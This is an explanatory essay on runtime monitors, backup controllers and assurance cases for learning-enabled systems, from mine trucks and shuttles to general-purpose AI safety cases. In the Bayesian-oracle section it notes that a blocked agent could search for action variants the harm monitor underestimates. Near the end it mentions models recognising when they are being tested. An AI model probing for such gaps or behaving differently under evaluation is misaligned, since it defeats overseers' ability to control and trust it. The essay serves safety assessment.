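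When a runtime monitor detects that its condition has been violated, a fallback controller takes over. The monitor must act while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a mine truck travels at 10 m/s, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 5 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking. If its lidar can be wrong by up to half a metre, the monitor must trigger the brakes by the time an obstacle appears to be 18 metres away. The fallback must also leave the vehicle in a safe state, and stopping is much safer in a mine than in the fast lane of a motorway.

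Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Dstl, set out a template for arguing that a monitored system is safe. The template includes an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. For the truck, these could check that the dust is not too thick for the lidar, that the lidar is working, and that the planned path is clear.

A monitor can also track a probability. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) studies an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer along a runway. The paper's model combines the images, the network's position estimates and the output of a detector for unusual images to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centre line, and can forecast that probability a short time ahead. If the probability drops too low, the aircraft could slow down or stop.

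The threshold for intervening must be chosen carefully. The model divides the runway's width into nine intervals, seven of them within 2 metres of the centre line. When the inputs are unlike anything in its data, it assigns each interval the same probability, so the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centre line comes out at 7/9, or 78%. A monitor that intervenes only when this probability falls below 75% would therefore not intervene when the aircraft's position is most uncertain.

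### A backup that may be perfect

As with two perception systems, an assessor can't simply multiply the failure rates of a controller and its backup to find how often both fail. If a learned controller fails in one dangerous situation in 1,000 and the backup in one in 100, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in 100,000, but both could fail together as often as one time in 1,000.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is justified. Call the controller A and the backup B, and suppose that either one can bring the system to a safe state. B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it operates. Instead of B's failure rate, the calculation uses the probability that B is not perfect:

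P(A and B both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is not perfect)

= P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

= 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

The first line holds because a perfect B never fails and an imperfect B, at worst, fails every time A does. The second line holds because a hard situation makes A more likely to fail but can't change whether B contains a flaw. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that this works only in special cases, where B is simple enough for perfection to be a real possibility.

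The 10⁻⁵ is an average over the assessor's uncertainty about B. There is a 99% chance that the system never fails in this way, and a 1% chance that it fails up to once in 1,000 situations. Over 100,000 dangerous situations, the chance of any failure is therefore at most 1%. A system with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in each situation would have a 63% chance of failing at least once over the same number of situations.

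The calculation treats the 10⁻³ and the 10⁻² as known, but an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developers misunderstood the problem. If they did, A fails 1% of the time and B has a 10% chance of being flawed. If they didn't, both are perfect. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the bound on joint failure rises tenfold to 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can get a conservative bound from three numbers, one of which is the probability that something undermines both channels at once.

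It is also hard to justify 99% confidence that software is perfect. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, by Zhao, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini and Wright, considers basing that confidence on experience with similar earlier systems. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 comparable systems without a flaw to reject a flaw rate above 1% at 95% confidence. Few developers have built that many, and a system that has not failed so far may still have flaws.

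Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to backups that intervene when they shouldn't. A reliable controller gives no protection against this, because the backup alone can cause a needless intervention. In an SRI essay, Rushby describes how this seems to have caused two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS function relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the airflow. The sensor appears to have been faulty in both crashes. As far as Rushby knew, the software did what its requirements specified.

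### Monitors that depend on learned perception

The same problem affects a monitor that relies on a neural network to perceive its surroundings. Suppose a car's monitor brakes whenever the perception network reports a pedestrian ahead. The braking code may be short enough for engineers to prove correct, as they can with some controllers. But that proof doesn't cover the network, which is known to miss pedestrians.

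This monitor's probability of imperfection is therefore 1, so the bound becomes 10⁻³ × 1, the same as with no monitor. A second network trained on different data may well catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it makes mistakes too, so its probability of imperfection is also 1. Engineers would have to measure how often both networks fail together, which takes about as much data as measuring any other rare failure.

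Rushby's essay proposes a system in which learned components would only build a model of the car's surroundings, and conventional software would decide what to do with it. Engineers could then assure the decisions by established methods and concentrate on whether the model is accurate. To test this, they could generate a simulated street, have the car build its model, and compare the two while gradually obscuring the lane markings. A separate, more conservative lane detector could serve as a monitor. Rushby admits that showing the model is accurate is still an unsolved problem.

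### Blocking actions that might cause harm

Engineers can't list every condition that a monitor should check for a general-purpose software agent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a monitor that estimates the probability that each action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability could be too high.

The monitor considers many theories of how the world works and updates their probabilities as data arrive. Suppose three theories remain, with these probabilities:

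| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 8% | 5% |
| 3 | 2% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 1.7%, but the true figure is 60% if theory 3 is right. The monitor therefore uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. It goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. If α is 0.05, it keeps theories 1 and 2 and bounds the chance of harm at 5%. If α is 0.01, it also keeps theory 3, and the bound rises to 60%.

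Bengio and colleagues prove conditions under which such a bound is valid. If the true theory is among those considered, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. So if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the monitor always keeps the true theory and the monitor's bound is never below the true chance of harm. Unlike the basic conformal guarantee, this result does not require exchangeable data. They also prove a simpler bound for independent data from a fixed distribution, but it holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

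This approach requires the monitor to be extremely cautious. In a simulated game used to test the idea, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options to earn rewards, and the game explodes if a reward is too large. There are 1,024 equally probable theories about how the rewards work. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so the monitor has to consider theories that are thousands of times less probable than the leading one. When α was close to zero, the monitor blocked almost every action. Larger values let the agent earn more, but the monitor then usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions.

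Small risks also add up over many actions. Even a monitor that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Keeping the total risk over 25 actions below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action.

The true theory is guaranteed to be on the list in the game, but nobody can guarantee this for the real world. If the list omits the true theory, a monitor can give a wrong estimate with high confidence. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories, how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something a computer can predict, and how to avoid blocking harmless actions. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an AI system that can make such estimates and block another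 system's dangerous actions.

Any practical version would have to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, which will make errors. An agent whose action was blocked could search for a variant whose risk the network underestimates. The network's errors on such variants would be much worse than the errors engineers measured beforehand.

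## Joining the evidence into one assurance case

An assessor rarely has one result that settles whether a system is safe. Suppose the town with the driverless shuttle has a proof about its braking controller, recordings of its camera's errors, a set of replayed conflicts, and 300,000 miles without an injury. Together, these must support the claim that the shuttle, on its route in daylight, injures someone less than once in ten million miles. By the rule of three, the mileage rejects only rates above one in 100,000 miles, a hundred times the target. The other results must justify lowering that bound a hundredfold, and each depends on assumptions that need support from elsewhere in the case.

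### A small case for a shuttle

This example uses invented numbers to show how the results could fit together. A conflict is any occasion when somebody is in the shuttle's path or about to enter it. The shuttle met 20 conflicts in its 300,000 miles, which rules out a rate above one per 10,000 miles at 95% confidence. To meet the target, no more than one conflict in 1,000 can end in an injury.

The developer allots half of that to people who are visible from at least 40 metres away. Engineers have proved that the controller stops in time for them if the camera misjudges the gap by no more than 1 metre. In 1,999 recorded conflicts the error never exceeded 1 metre, so by conformal prediction the chance of a larger error next time is at most 1 in 2,000. The other half is for people who appear closer than 40 metres, where the proof doesn't apply. Engineers replay 6,000 such conflicts without an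 injury, which rejects an injury rate above 1 in 2,000. Together these give

1/10,000 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000) = 1/10,000,000

| Result | What it contributes | Assumption | Support for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the controller | The shuttle stops in time if the gap error is at most 1 m | The brakes work as modelled | Track tests of the brakes |
| Camera recordings | The error exceeds 1 m in at most 1 conflict in 2,000 | Future conflicts resemble the recorded ones | A monitor that stops the shuttle in fog or at dusk |
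| Monitor | The shuttle runs only in conditions like those recorded | It detects fog in time, and stopping is safe | Sensor tests and a survey of the route |
| Replays | Fewer than 1 late-appearing person in 2,000 is hurt | Simulated people move as real ones do | Comparison with logged conflicts |
| Mileage | Fewer than one conflict per 10,000 miles | Traffic stays much the same | Counting conflicts in service |

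The shuttle has met only 20 conflicts, so nearly all the recordings and replays must come from test tracks and other vehicles. The weakest part of the case is the assumption that pedestrians elsewhere behave like pedestrians on this route. The monitor can keep the shuttle out of fog, but it can't show that this assumption holds, so the case needs a separate argument for it.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 as a stricter way of building and judging such cases. It requires every argument step to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger claim must be true. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that if the smaller claims only suggest the larger one, the reasoning is faulty or a claim is missing.

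Each step can have a side-claim, which states the conditions that make the reasoning valid. The shuttle calculation needs the side-claim that the shuttle can injure people only in conflicts. That claim is false, because the shuttle's doors can close on a passenger. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, even though the arithmetic is correct and every result in the table could be true.

Evidence enters the argument in two stages. The developer first makes a claim about "something measured", such as that the camera's error stayed below 1 metre in 1,999 recordings. The developer then uses this to support a claim about "something useful", here that the error will rarely exceed 1 metre on this route. Separating the two claims forces the developer to justify the inference from one to the other, which distribution shift can invalidate. The assessor also uses confirmation measures at this stage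 to weigh the evidence.

Anyone can challenge the case by attaching a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Until someone resolves the defeater, the claim it targets and every claim above it count as unsupported. If the defeater is right, the developer has to change the argument or the system. For the doors, that might mean adding a pressure sensor and a new branch of the argument about passengers getting on and off. If the defeater is wrong, the developer keeps it in the case with the reasons it is wrong, so that the next reviewer with the same worry can find the answer.

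Some doubts cannot be removed. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that tolerates two faults, which seems enough for any expected mission, though a third fault could still occur. The developer may accept such a doubt if the risk, given its likelihood and consequences, is small enough. Small doubts can also add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

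The aim is what they call indefeasible justification, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They examine a case from four perspectives:

- logical soundness, or whether the evidence and reasoning establish the top claim;
- probabilistic assessment, or how strongly they support it;
- dialectical examination, in which people look for defeaters and try to resolve them;
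- residual risks, or how much harm the accepted doubts could do.

Soundness is the main requirement and the probability is optional. An assessor finishes with a "sentencing statement" that records their understanding of the system, their view of the case and their decision.

This is a demanding standard, but an assessor can apply it only to doubts that somebody has raised.

### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

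A case can be sound and still leave an assessor wondering how sure to be. The simplest way to put a number on it is to multiply the confidence in each claim:

confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

This is correct if the claims are independent and all of them have to be true. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

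Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower limit on confidence in the whole case, even if the claims are related. Suppose an assessor of the shuttle is 95% confident in each of the conflict rate, the camera bound and the replays, 99% in the proof and its model of the brakes, 98% in the monitor, and 90% in the side-claim that nothing else can hurt people. The doubts add up to 28%, so confidence in the whole case is at least 72%. Multiplying the confidences gives 75%, but this assumes the claims are independent.

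Both results are much lower than any of the individual figures, and a real case has hundreds of claims. The results can also rise when the argument gets weaker. If the developer deleted the monitor from the case, the product would rise from 75% to 76%, because there would be one fewer claim to doubt. The arithmetic can't reveal this problem, but Assurance 2.0 should, because the argument would no longer be deductive without the monitor.

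Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both calculations but withdrew them for general use in August 2025. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they choose a formula according to why an argument has several parts. They multiply the doubts if two independent pieces of evidence support the same claim. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from analysing the code, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. They average the confidence in each part if the parts cover separate hazards, weighting each by its hazard's share of the risk. If three hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in the corresponding parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%.

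These formulas can still give strange answers. In their testing example, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by 90% confidence that the two kinds of evidence are diverse enough, which gives about 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although also analysing the code should not reduce confidence in it. If the two kinds of evidence overlap completely, confidence should fall back to 95%, which is the limit of their own formula for overlapping evidence.

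The weighted average also needs careful interpretation. If a shuttle faces 21 equally important hazards and an assessor is 99% confident that it can handle each one, the average is 99%, but the chance that it can handle all 21 is only 81% if the hazards are independent. The average is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the shuttle will cope with the next hazard it meets, but not of the chance that its developers have dealt with every hazard.

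### How a calculation can hide a gap

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published methods for NASA. They tried to reproduce each method's own example, then altered it to see whether the method would give an implausible answer. Nine of the methods did. They could not test the other three this way because two had no worked example and the third's example was unsuitable.

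The most worrying fault was that strong evidence in one place could mask missing or contrary evidence in another. Suppose the shuttle has two hazards, with 99% confidence about one and no evidence about the other. A simple average gives 49.5%. If the developer splits the well-covered hazard into 20 smaller ones, each still at 99%, the average over all 21 hazards rises to 94%, even though there is no new evidence and the shuttle is as dangerous as before. Graydon and Holloway also found this sensitivity to how people divide up hazards.

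Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the methods work. Only two had any empirical assessment. In one, 31 master's students judged a few argument steps, and the researchers used their answers both to tune the method and to check it. In the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation and gave their opinion of the method. Graydon and Holloway concluded that people should not base decisions about critical systems on such calculations without further validation.

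Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the methods failed because people used probability where they should have used logic. In Assurance 2.0, a hazard without evidence leaves the top claim unsupported, so nobody should calculate a confidence for that claim. They say their new formulas are not susceptible to the counterexamples. This is a good answer to missing evidence, but it doesn't validate the confidence figures for a case that passes the logical check. Validating them would require comparing many past figures with how often the claims turned out to be true.

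Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. One obstacle is the extra work. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that three such methods would take 13, 14 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 parts. They assumed five minutes for each judgment about a piece of evidence and did not time anyone. These judgments account for 11 of the 13 hours for the fastest method. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that someone signed a document, but it would not be enough to decide whether 1,999 recordings from other vehicles resemble conflicts on the shuttle's route.

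Refusing to use numbers has risks too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But before the Challenger disaster, managers trusted numerical risk estimates over their engineers' worries about the seals.

### Updating confidence during operation

A single probability can't distinguish between mixed evidence and no evidence. Subjective logic does this by splitting an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, a common version is

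belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

After one success and one failure, belief and disbelief are both 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.5. After a thousand of each, belief and disbelief are almost 0.5 and uncertainty is 0.001. An ordinary estimate would be 50% in both cases.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use subjective logic to update confidence in a safety argument while the system operates. Their example is a neural network that finds traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then added some uncertainty by hand because the test data might not be good enough.

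In simulated driving, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and counts a frame as a violation if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. The method adds these observations to the earlier evidence, then penalizes any violations by moving some belief to disbelief. Suppose two of the ten frames are violations. Adding the ten observations to the original test counts would leave belief at about 0.955 before the penalty. Disbelief based on the ten frames alone is 2/12, and if the penalty moves that share of belief to disbelief, belief drops to about 0.80.

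The penalty is deliberately harsher than Bayes' rule, so that a few violations can trigger a response even after thousands of successes. In the simulations, belief fell after violations and recovered slowly, while a stretch without violations strengthened it. A short night-time drive provided little data, so considerable uncertainty remained. These results show that the method reacts as its designers intended, but not that a belief of 0.80 corresponds to any particular chance of an accident.

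The monitor counts a frame with no cones nearby as a success, so driving along an empty road increases confidence in the cone detector, even one that misses every cone. Developers could fix this by ignoring such frames. The monitor also relies on the simulator's record of where the cones are, which is harder to replace because on a real road it would need another way to detect the cones the network had missed. Finally, the method assumes that successive windows are independent, although one badly placed cone could cause violations in several of them.

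*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes carrying these opinions from the evidence through the whole argument to the top claim, which would preserve the distinction between doubt and ignorance. However, the earlier criticism also applies to subjective logic, because one of the nine methods for which Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples combines opinions of this kind.

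### Doubt about the argument itself

However an assessor arrives at a confidence figure, the remaining doubt can matter more than the failure rate in the claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show this with a short calculation. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a new aircraft has a catastrophic failure on at most one flight in a billion. If the argument for that claim is wrong, the assessor is sure only that the rate is no worse than one in 1,000. The expected rate is then at most

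0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is one in 100,000 flights, or 10,000 times the rate in the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. The table applies the same formula to some possible improvements.

| Change | Expected failure rate, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| The claimed rate is 1,000 times lower | 1 in 100,000 |
| Confidence in the claim rises to 99.9% | 1 in a million |
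| If the claim is wrong, there is still a 90% chance that the rate is at most 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| If the claim is wrong, the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10 million |

Checking the argument more thoroughly helps, as does having a second argument that would still hold if the main one failed, but making the claim more ambitious does not. Because a simple backup can support that second argument, there is good reason to add a backup even to a system that already seems safe enough on paper.

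The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong such assessments can be. The 737 MAX software seems to have met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have prevented the crashes. At Fukushima, the 2011 tsunami was higher than the plant's defences allowed for and flooded the emergency generators. In each case, the rest of the safety argument depended on a wrong assumption.

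Safe operation reduces this doubt slowly. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80% confident that a system fails on at most one mission in 100,000. That assessor needs 1,000 missions without an accident before they can put the expected failure rate at one in 10,000. For the aircraft above, the same conservative Bayesian method gives an expected rate of nearly five in a billion even after a million safe flights, and most of that rate still comes from doubt about the argument.

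The calculation also shows what the shuttle's 300,000 miles are good for. They fall far short of demonstrating one injury in ten million miles, but they limit how bad things are likely to be if the rest of the case is wrong. Suppose the assessor has 90% confidence in the case and takes one in 100,000 miles as the worst rate otherwise. The expected rate is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

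or about one injury in 900,000 miles. This is 11 times the claimed rate, and the town should probably use it when deciding how many shuttles to start with.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to general-purpose AI systems, which are much harder to describe than a shuttle on a fixed route. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a template for an "inability" case, which argues that a model can't cause a certain kind of harm. Their top claim was that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

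Barrett and colleagues examined one small fragment of the case, the claim that the developer could take the model offline within seven days of a new type of AI-enabled attack. This requires the developer to detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and shut the model down within another day. Including side-claims, the fragment has seven parts, to which they gave illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying these probabilities gives 17% confidence, and the sum-of-doubts method gives zero. To reach 95% by either method, every part would need a probability of about 99.3%.

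Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) discuss this example as one of the cases where the older calculations are still appropriate, because all three stages have to succeed. But the stages are not independent, since the same team and budget may support all three, and fast detection leaves more time for the shutdown.

Barrett and colleagues found the numbers more useful for deciding what to investigate. With their invented figures, confidence would rise from 17% to 25% if they refuted the defeater that monitoring might not detect an attack in time, but only to 20% if they refuted the defeater that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. They also suggest getting the probabilities from a panel of language models acting as experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though similar models could all make the same mistake.

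The method is poorly suited to hazards that nobody knows in advance. The case relies on monitoring because no one can test a model for attacks that haven't been invented. But if someone doubts the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires assessing the risk, which depends on how harmful the unknown attacks would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that society could withstand an attack the developer didn't foresee.

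Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Once a model can cause the harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards will control the model or that it can be trusted not to cause the harm. An argument based on trust relies mostly on evidence of how the model behaves, and that evidence is much weaker if the model recognises when it is being tested.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer reusable templates for such cases and try them on an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. They identify three features of general-purpose AI that conventional cases handle badly. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. There is often no agreed correct answer to test against. And when an organisation builds on another company's model, that company may change the model without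 notice, leaving the organisation with evidence about a version it no longer uses.

When there is no correct answer, Lee and colleagues' templates allow a comparison, such as a claim that the AI system is no riskier than the process it replaces. This is practical, but the old process may never have been assessed. An assessor using Assurance 2.0 would ask for a side-claim that the old process was acceptably safe, with supporting evidence. Lee and colleagues also accept inductive arguments and arguments that infer the best explanation from observations, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby want every gap in such arguments filled with an explicit claim.

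The stricter approach exposes more assumptions, but for a large language model it may leave the assessor with a list of claims that nobody can support. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls, and they consider "near-complete understanding" of how a system works essential to justified confidence. Developers of general-purpose models don't have that understanding. They can still use defeaters to record what they don't know, and they can make a narrower claim about the safeguards around the model, such as that these prevent it from sending messages outside a test network.
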